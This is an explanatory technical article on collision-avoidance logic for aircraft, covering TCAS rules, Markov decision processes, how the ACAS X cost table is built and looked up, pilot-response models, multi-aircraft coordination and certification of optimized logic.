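# Approximate dynamic programming for trusted collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft

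## Collision avoidance, dynamic programming and certification in brief

An airborne collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one is on a collision course, recommends or commands an escape manoeuvre, called an advisory, in the last minute before the two would meet. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other is the intruder. Airliners mostly use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose logic engineers wrote by hand as a large set of if-then rules. Its successor, ACAS X, takes its advisories from a table of numbers computed by dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions when the outcome of each is uncertain. Logic computed this way has done better than the hand-written rules in simulation. It is also harder to understand, which is a problem because an aviation authority has to approve it before it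 can be used in flight. The problem is greatest for unmanned aircraft, where nobody on board can overrule a bad advisory.

### The last of three layers

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides the management of conflicts between aircraft into strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. Strategic conflict management takes place before take-off, in the design of airspace and flight plans, for example by assigning odd altitudes to eastbound aircraft and even altitudes to westbound ones. Air traffic controllers provide separation, normally by keeping aircraft three to five miles apart laterally or 1,000 ft apart vertically. Where no controller is in charge, pilots must watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them, a duty that aviation rules call "see and avoid". Collision avoidance is used when these measures have failed. It runs on equipment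 aboard the ownship, independently of the controller, so a mistake on the ground need not affect it.

The layers together have worked very well for airliners. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet traffic has grown eightfold since 1970, while the mid-air collision rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold, to about one collision per 650 million flight hours. TCAS accounts for only part of that fall, since radar, transponders and procedures improved over the same years. In American general aviation, where pilots often rely on see and avoid and few cockpits have collision-avoidance equipment, the rate is about one per 4 million flight hours, roughly 160 times as high. The comparison is loose, because light aircraft also crowd together near small airports, but it gives some idea of how reliable see and avoid is as a last resort.

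An unmanned aircraft has the same duty as a crewed one to see and avoid other traffic, but no pilot on board to look for it. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains why fitting TCAS is not enough to meet that duty. TCAS detects only aircraft with working transponders, the radios that answer an incoming signal with the aircraft's altitude, so it cannot detect gliders, balloons and many ultralights. Its designers also assumed that a pilot on board could look for the intruder and notice when something was wrong. A remote pilot reacts late because the advisory has to travel down a radio link and the command back up. In simulations of the Global Hawk, a large military drone, collision risk rose sharply once this delay passed 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude, and with a long enough delay TCAS could create more risk than it removed.

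The obvious solution is to let the aircraft respond automatically, but this relies more heavily on the logic because it removes the crew's check on each decision. Regulators certified TCAS only as an advisory system and left the final decision to the crew, largely because TCAS has no information about storms, terrain, controllers' instructions or aircraft without transponders.

### How TCAS chooses an advisory

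TCAS interrogates nearby transponders about once a second and estimates each intruder's range, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then projects both aircraft forward in straight lines at their current velocities and computes the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small enough, it issues an alert. The first alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude, and only prompts the crew to look for the traffic. The actual advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision.

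To choose between climbing and descending, the logic projects one manoeuvre in each direction. Both projections assume that the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 ft/min, while the intruder keeps its current vertical rate. The logic selects the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach. If the intruder also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. TCAS does not advise turns because its bearing estimate is too poor to tell left from right reliably.

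Once TCAS has chosen a direction, it selects the weakest advisory that provides enough separation. Kuchar and Drumm give the example of an ownship descending at 1,000 ft/min when the alert comes. The logic projects five manoeuvres of increasing strength. The mildest one that yields the required 400 ft of separation is to slow the descent to 500 ft/min, so TCAS issues that advisory to the crew. If the intruder had been 100 ft higher, the advisory would have been "don't descend", and if it had been 200 ft higher, "climb". Further rules determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory as the encounter develops.

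### What TCAS achieves, and where it fails

Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in simulation. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Fewer than one in ten, on the estimate that Katz and colleagues cite, would be an actual collision, but the definition lets a simulator treat aircraft as points and ignore their shapes. The standard measure of safety is then the risk ratio:

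risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) ÷ P(NMAC without it)

A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and lower is safer.

In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from an encounter model, a probability model of how aircraft move when they pass close to each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted the model to nine months of American radar data. The table compares the study's results for version 7.1 with earlier ones from a European encounter model.

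| Situation | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ownship has TCAS | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| Both have TCAS, one crew ignores it | 9.6% | 20.2% |
| Both have TCAS, both crews respond | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The figures usually quoted for TCAS, a reduction in risk of about 8 times with one aircraft equipped and about 62 times with both, come from the American column. They depend on the airspace, and in the European model the first figure drops to between 4 and 5. One reason is that the European encounters contain more climbing and descending aircraft, which TCAS tracks less well. Within the American model, under the earlier version 7.0, the risk ratio was 10.8% against level intruders and 16.1% against the rest. All the figures also depend on how pilots respond. When one crew ignores its advisory, nearly half of the remaining NMACs would not have happened without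 TCAS.

Pilots often don't respond to TCAS advisories as the logic assumes. Lincoln Laboratory monitored advisories around Boston for about 190 days in 2005 and 2006, and Kuchar and Drumm report that only 13% of responses to a "climb" advisory were as prompt and as strong as assumed. In 63% of cases the crew went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they went the wrong way. Some of those crews could presumably see the intruder and judged the advisory unnecessary. Alerts that are usually unnecessary also teach people to ignore them. The monitors recorded 1,725 advisories, one for every 116 flight hours, and many came on the approaches to Boston's parallel runways, where pilots may legally keep their own distance from the aircraft alongside.

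The collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 showed the danger of always assuming that pilots will follow a TCAS advisory. A controller told the crew of a Tu-154 airliner to descend just as TCAS advised them to climb, and they descended. The crew of a Boeing 757 freighter followed their own TCAS advisory to descend, and 71 people died. Reversing both advisories would probably have prevented the collision, but only the TCAS unit with the lower transponder address could trigger a reversal. That unit was on the Tu-154, and it kept projecting the climb that the crew were not flying, which looked safe until the final seconds. Even if the 757's unit had had priority, a rule requiring at least 100 ft of vertical separation would have blocked the reversal, because the aircraft were never that far apart.

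Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, proposed a repair that makes TCAS check what the ownship is actually doing. Lincoln Laboratory tested it on simulated encounters in which one crew disobeys. Where the repair made a difference, it increased separation 92% of the time, prevented an NMAC 22% of the time and caused one 2% of the time. But Espindle and colleagues note that when both crews obey, a study with the European model had found a slightly higher risk ratio with the repair than without it, which nobody could have predicted from the text of the rule alone.

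This difficulty was not new. Drumm (1996) records that version 6.04 of the logic came out in late 1992 to cut nuisance advisories, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required version 6.04a by the end of 1994 to correct a potential safety problem in 6.04 and the version before it. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe the logic as difficult to modify and ill suited to new kinds of sensor. Katz and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the structure of the rules, because changing one parameter can shift both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that only extensive simulation reveals. Regulators benefit from being able to read each rule on its own, but the rules' combined behaviour has to be tested like that of any other complicated system.

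### Decisions as a Markov decision process

In dynamic programming, the designer specifies what can happen and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out what to do. This description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts: a set of states, here the positions and velocities of the two aircraft; a set of actions, here the possible advisories and "no advisory"; the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′; and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Penalties are negative rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that matters, such as the advisory already in force, must be part of the state.

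A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value function gives, for each state, the total reward to expect from following the policy from there on. The best policy satisfies an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman. With k steps left to go, it reads

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) }

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the average value of the states it may lead to. Since the values for k steps need only those for k − 1, the computer can begin at the end, where the outcome is plain, and work backwards. Each such calculation is a backup. With costs in place of rewards the maximum becomes a minimum and nothing else changes.

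*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a backward procedure, which a small example with invented numbers can illustrate. Two time steps before the aircraft pass, the ownship is at one of five levels relative to the intruder, from +2 (well above) to −2 (well below). Being at level 0 when they pass carries a penalty of 100. Issuing an advisory carries a penalty of 8 per step for the disturbance. Without an advisory, the ownship stays at its level with probability 0.5 and drifts one level up or down with probability 0.25 each. A "climb" advisory moves it up one level with probability 0.8 and has no effect with probability 0.2, because the pilot may be slow. A "descend" advisory moves it down one level with the same probabilities. Aircraft more than two levels apart count as safe.

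When the ownship is at level 0 with one step to go, doing nothing leads to a collision half the time, at an expected cost of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Climbing and descending each have an expected cost of 28, made up of 8 for the advisory and 0.2 × 100 = 20 for the collision risk, so 28 is the lowest cost at this level. At level +1, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.25 × 100 = 25 and climbing costs only the 8 for the advisory, so climbing is best.

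One step earlier, again at level 0, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 × 28 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 8 = 18. Climbing has an expected cost of 8 + 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 28 = 20, so this time waiting is the better choice.

| Level of the ownship | Cost when the aircraft pass | Best cost, one step before | Best cost, two steps before |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 0 (no advisory) | 2 (no advisory) |
| +1 | 0 | 8 (climb) | 9.6 (climb) |
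| 0 | 100 | 28 (climb or descend) | 18 (no advisory) |
| −1 | 0 | 8 (descend) | 9.6 (descend) |
| −2 | 0 | 0 (no advisory) | 2 (no advisory) |

A straight-line projection from level 0 would show a certain collision. The backup also includes the chance that the aircraft drift apart unaided and the availability of a good manoeuvre one step later, which together make waiting slightly better than alerting early. This preference for waiting follows from the probabilities and costs, without an explicit rule.

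Dynamic programming is efficient because its backups visit each state and action once per time step, rather than listing every possible trajectory. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that a realistic collision-avoidance model has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe.

### Too many states, and approximate dynamic programming

The difficulty is the number of states. Position and velocity are continuous, so the designer has to divide them into a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 20 points per variable, two variables need 400 grid points and five need 3.2 million. Describing two aircraft fully in three dimensions takes at least nine variables (three for relative position and three for each velocity), or 512 billion points. Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Kochenderfer and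 colleagues describe their collision-avoidance problem as having as many as 10 million states, which is possible only because they leave out most of the horizontal geometry.

Approximate dynamic programming (ADP) represents the value function with a limited set of parameters instead of listing an exact value for every state. Typically, the computer samples some states, performs the backup at each using its current approximation, fits the parameters to the results, and repeats. Each round uses approximate values from the previous one, so errors can accumulate, and an approximation that fits well at the sampled states may be poor between them.

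Three kinds of approximation matter for aircraft. The simplest is an interpolated grid, which stores values at fairly coarse points and takes a weighted average of the surrounding ones for any state that falls between them. This is how ACAS X reads its table. Interpolation allows a coarser grid but does nothing about the exponential growth, so the designer still has to keep the variables few. Linear features go further. The designer chooses some informative quantities φ₁(s), …, φₙ(s), such as the distance between the aircraft, and the computer fits a weight θ to each:

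V(s) ≈ θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s)

A short list of weights can then replace millions of grid points, provided that the features capture the shape of the value function. A neural network builds its own features using many more weights. It is flexible and more compact than a large table, but harder to inspect because its weights have no individual meaning.

In flight, the true state is uncertain because sensors are noisy and transponders report altitude only in steps of 25 or 100 ft. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP policy chooses an action based on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and every new measurement updates that belief.

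### How a collision-avoidance system wins approval

Approval begins with minimum operational performance standards (MOPS), which state what the system must do and how to test it. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions agree on the MOPS, which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe usually publish jointly. The MOPS for TCAS include the logic in pseudocode so that every manufacturer implements the same rules. A regulator such as the FAA then issues a technical standard order, which sets the requirements for a unit, largely by referring to the MOPS. Installation requires separate approval. The applicant must show that the equipment works safely in a given type of aircraft, and then receives a type certificate or a supplement to one. Procedures and training are also needed. For example, pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory over a controller's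 conflicting instruction.

The software in the unit has to meet a separate document, RTCA's DO-178C of 2011, which American and European regulators accept as a way to show that airborne software works as intended. Under DO-178C, software is graded from level E to level A according to how serious a failure would be, and each higher level requires more evidence. For the more critical levels, the developer writes high-level requirements, refines them into detailed ones, writes code to meet those and tests the code against them. The developer must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to a requirement. The developer also measures which parts of the code the tests exercise, including, at level A, the individual conditions inside each decision. The developer must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

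A rule-based system suits this scheme. "Choose the direction that gives the greater vertical separation" is a requirement that a few lines of code can implement and a test can check. When the behaviour lies in a table of computed numbers, the program that looks up the table is short, and its requirements are easy to state and trace. Kochenderfer and colleagues count this in favour of the table, which authorities can standardize and certify once and manufacturers can update without changing their code. But the table's entries determine whether to climb or wait, so verifying the program does not verify those decisions. DO-178C covers data files and requires the developer to verify that their values are correct, which presupposes an independent statement of the correct values. For millions of optimized entries, no such statement exists apart from the optimizer's own output. The standards now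 under discussion for machine learning must address the same gap.

An authority can still examine the probabilities and costs used in the optimization and test the result over a great many encounters, but neither is as direct as reading a rule. In the small example above, suppose the designer lowers the cost of an advisory from 8 to 5. Two steps before the aircraft pass, at level 0, waiting now costs 15 and climbing 14, so the entry changes from "no advisory" to an immediate manoeuvre, even though the lookup code and the requirements behind it have not changed.

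## How ACAS X computes its avoidance policy

ACAS X grew out of research that the FAA's TCAS office sponsored at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) computed a first policy under strong simplifying assumptions: the system could not change an advisory after issuing it, the aircraft moved in effectively two dimensions, the pilot always responded in the same way, and the sensors were perfect. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) relaxed these assumptions one at a time and published the grid, probabilities and costs in enough detail to check the arithmetic. Their figures describe a prototype and may differ from those in later ACAS X tables, but Katz and colleagues describe the same construction for the accepted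 system.

### The vertical table and its size

*Planning under Uncertainty for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (Temizer, 2011) uses up to 13 variables to describe a single unmanned aircraft, including its roll, pitch and yaw and how fast each is changing. Describing two aircraft this way can take 26 variables, far too many for a grid. The ACAS X table for vertical advisories uses only five variables.

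| Variable | Grid in the 2011 prototype | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 ft, every 100 ft | 21 |
| Vertical rate of the ownship | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
| Time to loss of horizontal separation, τ | 0 to 40 s, every second | 41 |
| Previous advisory, with the seconds left until the pilot responds | no grid needed | 23 |

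The system can issue no advisory, or a first advisory to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min. After a first advisory, it can issue four others. Two strengthen an earlier advisory by calling for 2,500 ft/min. The other two reverse or weaken an earlier advisory by calling for 1,500 ft/min again, flown more sharply. In the simplest pilot model, the pilot begins to respond exactly 5 seconds after a first advisory and 3 seconds after a change. The last variable has to include this countdown as well as the advisory, so it takes 1 + 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 23 values.

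Multiplying the number of points for each variable gives 8.7 million states. For each state, the table stores one cost for every advisory the system may issue. There are three costs when no advisory is in force and four otherwise (continue, cancel and two possible changes). Each of the 379,701 combinations of the first four variables therefore has 3 + 22 × 4 = 91 costs, for a total of about 34.6 million. At 8 bytes per number, the table occupies 276 million bytes, which agrees with the 263 MB that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos report if a megabyte is 2²⁰ bytes. A single processor core computed the table in less than a minute.

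### Replacing horizontal motion with a time

The vertical table represents horizontal motion only by τ, the number of seconds until the intruder comes within 500 ft horizontally, and omits range, bearing and heading. The prototype also tracks the range, the relative speed, and the angle between the relative velocity and the line to the intruder. A grid for these three variables has 730,000 points, and combining each point with every vertical state would have required more than a terabyte of storage.

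The designers avoided this by separating what the system controls from what it does not. A system that only advises climbs and descents controls the vertical variables and leaves the horizontal ones alone, so two smaller calculations can replace the large one. The first computes Jₖ(v, a), the expected cost of issuing advisory a in vertical state v if the aircraft will lose horizontal separation in exactly k seconds. The second computes Dₖ(u), the probability that a pair of aircraft in horizontal state u will lose separation in exactly k seconds. It also runs backwards. D₀ is 1 if the aircraft are already within 500 ft and 0 otherwise, and for aircraft still further apart

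Dₖ(u) = Σ P(u′ | u) · Dₖ₋₁(u′)

In flight, the system combines the two:

J(u, v, a) = Σₖ Dₖ(u) · Jₖ(v, a)

with one more term for the chance that the aircraft stay apart beyond the 40 seconds or so that the table covers. The two sets of numbers together take up about 500 MB.

The separation is exact only if the advisory has no effect on horizontal motion. This assumption fails if the intruder's pilot sees the ownship climb and turns away, or if the ownship's crew turns while climbing. The method also treats the encounter as over once the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally. That is reasonable when they meet head-on and pass in a second or two, but aircraft flying nearly parallel can stay within 500 ft for much longer. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore added five extra backups at τ = 0 so that the policy can still alert when the aircraft are already close. Each Jₖ also assumes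 a known time. Averaging over k accounts for the present uncertainty about timing but treats every later decision as if the timing were known, which makes the expected costs somewhat too low.

An alternative is to skip the second calculation and estimate τ much as TCAS does, by dividing the range by the closing speed. In a million simulated encounters, the policy alerted 939,745 times and allowed one NMAC with this estimate, compared with 540,113 alerts and two NMACs with the full distribution. Division tends to overstate the risk because it treats an intruder that will pass well to one side much like one on a collision course. The full distribution accounts for the likely miss distance, but it is more sensitive to bearing errors because it needs the intruder's bearing, which a TCAS sensor measures poorly.

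For aircraft that can avoid a collision by turning, ACAS X has a second table that represents horizontal motion in detail and reduces vertical motion to a single number, τ, which here means the time to loss of vertical separation. Katz and colleagues list the other variables as the range, the bearing, the relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft and the previous advisory. This table is harder to keep small because a turn changes the geometry in two dimensions. As an illustration, a grid with 21 points for each of the first five variables and 41 for τ, as in the vertical prototype, would have 167 million points before counting the previous advisory, 441 times as many as the vertical one. This growth is why researchers have looked to neural networks for a more compact form.

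### Modelling the aircraft and the pilot

The transition probabilities come from a simple model of flight in which each aircraft's vertical acceleration is drawn every second from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 3 ft/s². When the ownship's pilot is carrying out an advisory, the ownship instead accelerates as instructed until it reaches the target rate. To keep the sum short, the computation includes only five cases: neither aircraft accelerates, with probability 1/3, or one of them accelerates up or down by one standard deviation, with probability 1/6 for each of the four possibilities.

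The next state usually falls between grid points, so the computer divides its probability among the surrounding ones, with more going to the nearer points. If the relative altitude of two aircraft changes at 1,500 ft/min, it changes by 25 ft each second, a quarter of a grid step. The model instead changes it by a full 100 ft with probability 0.25 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.75. The average is right, but repeating this division spreads out the possible altitudes. After 20 seconds of steady flight, their standard deviation is about 190 ft, which is of the same order as the spread from the random accelerations. A finer grid would reduce this effect but enlarge the table.

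The right amount of randomness is uncertain. When Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos raised it above 3 ft/s², the policy alerted more often and allowed fewer NMACs. They also tried robust dynamic programming, in which each backup uses whichever of several transition models gives the highest expected cost. With models at 4, 6 and 8 ft/s², this reduced the NMAC probability from 8.75 to 2.95 per 10,000 encounters and raised the alert probability from 93.2% to 96.3%, compared with an ordinary policy at the same alert cost. The encounters came from a model fitted to radar data, which differs considerably from the model used in the optimization, so the gain did not depend on the random accelerations being accurate.

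The fixed 5-second delay is the least realistic part of the simple model, given how crews around Boston responded to TCAS. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that departures from the assumed response can degrade safety. The alternative is to give the pilot a fixed chance of responding in each second, 1/6 for a first advisory and 1/4 for a later one. The delay then follows a geometric distribution, with an average of 5 seconds for a first advisory and 3 for a later one. About 40% of pilots are still not responding 5 seconds after a first advisory, and 16% after 10 seconds. This distribution suits an MDP because the chance of a response in the next second is the same however long the pilot has already waited, so the state has to include only whether the pilot is responding, without a countdown. According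 to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X uses a geometric delay.

These pilot models still leave out pilots who manoeuvre against the advisory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge this omission, which is significant because many of the Boston crews went the wrong way. An unmanned aircraft that responds automatically would avoid this problem, but an intruder's crew could still manoeuvre against their own advisory.

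### The costs and the backward computation

The designers express their priorities as costs. In the first version of the prototype, an NMAC costs 1, a first advisory 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthening 0.009. Each second without an advisory subtracts 0.0001 from the total, which encourages the system to cancel advisories once the danger has passed. Ignoring the smaller terms, a first advisory is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than about one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say that they chose the values somewhat arbitrarily, and in other experiments they set the advisory cost at 0.001 or 0.1. Designers now tune such costs with surrogate models, which approximate the full simulations with less computation.

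The computation begins at τ = 0, where the cost is 1 if the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically and 0 if they are not. It then works outwards one second at a time:

Jₖ(v, a) = C(v, a) + Σ P(v′ | v, a) · minₐ′ Jₖ₋₁(v′, a′)

Here C is the cost of issuing the advisory, and the minimum assumes the best choice in every later second. The cost of issuing an advisory therefore accounts for the possibility of strengthening or reversing it later. TCAS does not do this, because it projects each manoeuvre as if it would never change.

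In one simulated encounter, two aircraft approached head-on, with the intruder climbing at about 1,100 ft/min. After 15 seconds the expected costs were 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. The costs of climbing and descending each include 0.01 for the advisory itself, so the other 0.002 or so of the descent's cost reflects the chance of an NMAC and of further advisories. Issuing no advisory had no immediate cost but a higher expected cost later. The system advised a descent because its total expected cost was the lowest, by 0.001. It strengthened the advisory eight seconds later when the intruder levelled off, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart vertically.

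### Where the policy looks wrong

The designers plot slices of the policy because 35 million costs are too many to inspect one by one. They hold the vertical rates and the previous advisory fixed, then colour each combination of relative altitude and time by the best advisory. Some regions of these plots look like mistakes at first sight.

When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, with about half a minute to go, the policy issues no advisory, even though it would issue one if the intruder were a little higher or lower. A small deviation by either aircraft will soon make it clear whether the ownship should pass above or below the intruder, and an advisory issued now could send it in the wrong direction. Waiting is better for the same reason as at level 0 in the small example of the previous section.

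The policy also issues no advisory in the last 5 seconds, when a collision may be almost certain. Under the fixed pilot delay, an advisory this late can't change the outcome and would only add a penalty. This would be a poor rule in a real cockpit, where some pilots respond faster. With a geometric delay, there is always some chance of an immediate response, so the alerting region extends closer to the collision. Katz and colleagues show a similar gap in their example, at states where neither a climb nor a descent would be enough to avoid a collision.

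In another region, the policy issues a climb advisory even though the intruder is above the ownship. In this slice, the ownship is already climbing at 1,500 ft/min and has no time to reverse and pass below, so the safest course is to keep climbing through the intruder's altitude before the two aircraft meet. When plenty of time remains, the policy may also keep a descent advisory in force while the ownship is still above the intruder.

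Some oddities in the policy come from assumptions about pilots rather than the physics of the encounter. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed the policy with two geometric pilot models. In the first, a pilot who receives a new advisory stops following the old one and has a 1/4 chance per second of starting the new one. In the second, the pilot keeps following the old advisory in the meantime. For a level ownship whose pilot is already following a descent advisory, the second model produces a region where the policy strengthens the descent. The first does not, because a stronger advisory would probably interrupt the descent already under way. A reviewer looking only at the table could not tell that a pilot assumption caused the missing region.

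### Looking up an advisory in flight

The table stores costs rather than advisories because the system has to interpolate between table entries, and there is no average of "climb" and "descend". If the intruder is 130 ft above the ownship, the system adds 70% of the cost stored at 100 ft to 30% of the cost stored at 200 ft. It does the same for the other continuous variables. Once it has interpolated the cost of each advisory, it picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

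This would be enough if the state were known. In the prototype's sensor model, the range has a typical error of 50 ft, the bearing has one of 10 degrees, and altitude arrives in steps of 25 ft. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining predictions with noisy measurements, turns these readings into a belief in the form of a set of possible states with weights. ACAS X then uses an approximation called QMDP. It averages the costs over the belief b and chooses the advisory that minimizes

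Σ b(s) · J(s, a)

The small example from the previous section shows why the averaging matters. Suppose that one step remains and the ownship is at level +2 with probability 0.6 and at level +1 with probability 0.4. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 25 = 10, and climbing has a cost of 8 in either state, so QMDP selects a climb. A system that acted on the most likely state would assume +2 and do nothing.

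QMDP ignores future uncertainty, because the costs in the table assume that the system will know the exact state from the next second on. Suppose that two steps remain in the example and the ownship is equally likely to be at +1 or −1. QMDP estimates the cost of waiting as 11 because it assumes that the right manoeuvre will be clear at the next step. If no better measurement arrives, the best choice at that step is to do nothing again, and the true expected cost of waiting is 25. Climbing at once has a cost of 32, so QMDP still makes the right choice here, even though its estimate for waiting is wrong.

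QMDP does not account for the value of gaining information, so it can choose badly when one action would improve the measurements more than another. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expect this to do little harm, since climbing or descending hardly affects how well a transponder-based sensor locates the intruder. The argument is weaker for a drone that relies on a camera or radar with a narrow field of view, because a turn may put the intruder outside that field. Temizer used a full POMDP for sensors of this kind, but only for vertical manoeuvres.

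The belief can also cover how the pilot is responding. Each second, the system compares the ownship's measured vertical rate with the rate expected under each possible response and adjusts the probabilities. Over Überlingen, TCAS kept projecting a climb that the Tu-154's crew were not flying. With this method, the probability of a climb would have fallen as the measurements contradicted it, and the policy could have changed the advisory without a special rule. But the pilot models omit manoeuvres opposite to the advisory, so the belief could have shifted only to "not responding", even though the crew were descending.

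ACAS X handles some requirements outside the table by adding online costs to the interpolated values just before it chooses an advisory. For example, it penalizes descents at low altitude, where the ground is the greater danger. The designers could have made height above ground another variable, but ten levels of height would have made the table ten times as large. An online cost affects only the present choice, though, and the table's values are still computed as if a descent will be available later. The system may therefore wait too long to climb. If the restriction were part of the MDP, the backward computation would account for it.

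### When the intruder has the system too

Two aircraft with the same table could still choose the same direction. If both are level at exactly the same altitude, they are in identical states, so the policy would give both crews the same advisory. In theory, the best remedy is for the aircraft to share all their measurements and choose a joint action, but the existing data link has too little capacity. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared several simpler schemes on 500,000 simulated encounters. A "joint" policy is optimized for both aircraft together, assuming both will manoeuvre, whereas a "single" policy assumes that the intruder will take no avoiding action.

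| Scheme | NMACs per million encounters, perfect sensors | NMACs per million encounters, TCAS sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Joint policy, no communication | 7.7 | 165 |
| Single policy, no communication | 7.0 | 30 |
| Joint policy, one aircraft decides for both | not tested | 15 |
| Single policy, second aircraft must choose a compatible direction | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| TCAS | 12 | 14 |

The uncommunicated joint policy does better than TCAS with perfect sensors, but sensor errors make it more than 20 times worse, because each aircraft relies on the other to do its part and their estimates of which is higher may differ. In one simulation both crews received advisories to descend, and the aircraft passed within 15 ft vertically and 356 ft horizontally. The single policy alerts earlier and more often. The most successful scheme combines it with a simple message about direction. The smallest figures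 are based on few events, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the joint policy's failure is too large to be explained by sampling error.

ACAS X uses this last kind of scheme, which also works with the TCAS units already in service. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft adds a large online cost to every incompatible advisory and chooses among the rest.

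Turns are harder to coordinate. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, for example both to the right, whereas an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. When paths cross, neither pattern is clearly better. According to Katz and colleagues, this is why the version of ACAS X for larger unmanned aircraft has a separate coordination table. The designers computed this table from another MDP in which the actions are the possible messages. The leading aircraft looks up its own turn, then the message to send.

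### Several intruders at once

When there are multiple intruders, ACAS X looks up the costs for each one as if it were alone and then combines them. A single table for two intruders would need at least two more variables, the second intruder's relative altitude and vertical rate, which would multiply the number of states on the prototype's grid by 441.

Responding only to the nearest intruder can fail badly. If the ownship is between two aircraft and slightly closer to the upper one, the system advises a descent towards the lower one. One of the simulated encounters shows a less obvious flaw in adding up the costs.

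| Advisory | Cost for intruder 1 | Cost for intruder 2 | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.00595 | 0.00100 | 0.00695 | 0.00595 |
| Climb | 0.00741 | 0.00100 | 0.00841 | 0.00741 |
| No advisory | 0.00601 | 0 | 0.00601 | 0.00601 |

The second intruder was moving away and posed no threat, so its costs of 0.001 are only the penalty for issuing an advisory, which the first intruder's costs already include. Counting the penalty twice gives "no advisory" the lowest total cost, although descending has the lowest cost for the first intruder alone. ACAS X avoids this double counting by taking the larger of the two costs for each advisory and choosing the advisory for which that cost is lowest. This method is called max-min fusion because, in terms of rewards, it maximizes the minimum. In 500,000 simulated encounters with two unequipped intruders and realistic sensor errors,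 summing the costs led to an NMAC in 2.32 of every 1,000 encounters, compared with 1.99 for max-min fusion, which issued more alerts.

Max-min fusion protects against the worst single intruder but not against several intruders combined. It may guide the ownship between two aircraft, leaving little room if one changes course. It can also reach a stalemate. Katz and colleagues give the example of two equally distant intruders on either side of the ownship. Turning either way is equally bad, so the system advises no manoeuvre until one side becomes safer.

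### Versions for unmanned aircraft and rotorcraft

ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS on airliners, uses the same vertical advisories as TCAS. The versions for larger unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu), small unmanned aircraft (ACAS sXu) and rotorcraft (ACAS Xr) have fewer vertical advisories, with lower target rates, because many of these aircraft cannot climb as fast as an airliner. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft/min gains 300 ft in 12 seconds, while one climbing at 500 ft/min takes 36 seconds, not counting the time to respond and accelerate.

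Dynamic programming is well suited to this kind of change. The designers lower the maximum rate in the model and recompute the table, and the new policy times its alerts to allow for the weaker manoeuvre. With hand-written rules, engineers would have to find and adjust each threshold that depends on a fast climb. However, aircraft with markedly different performance need different tables, and each table needs its own testing.

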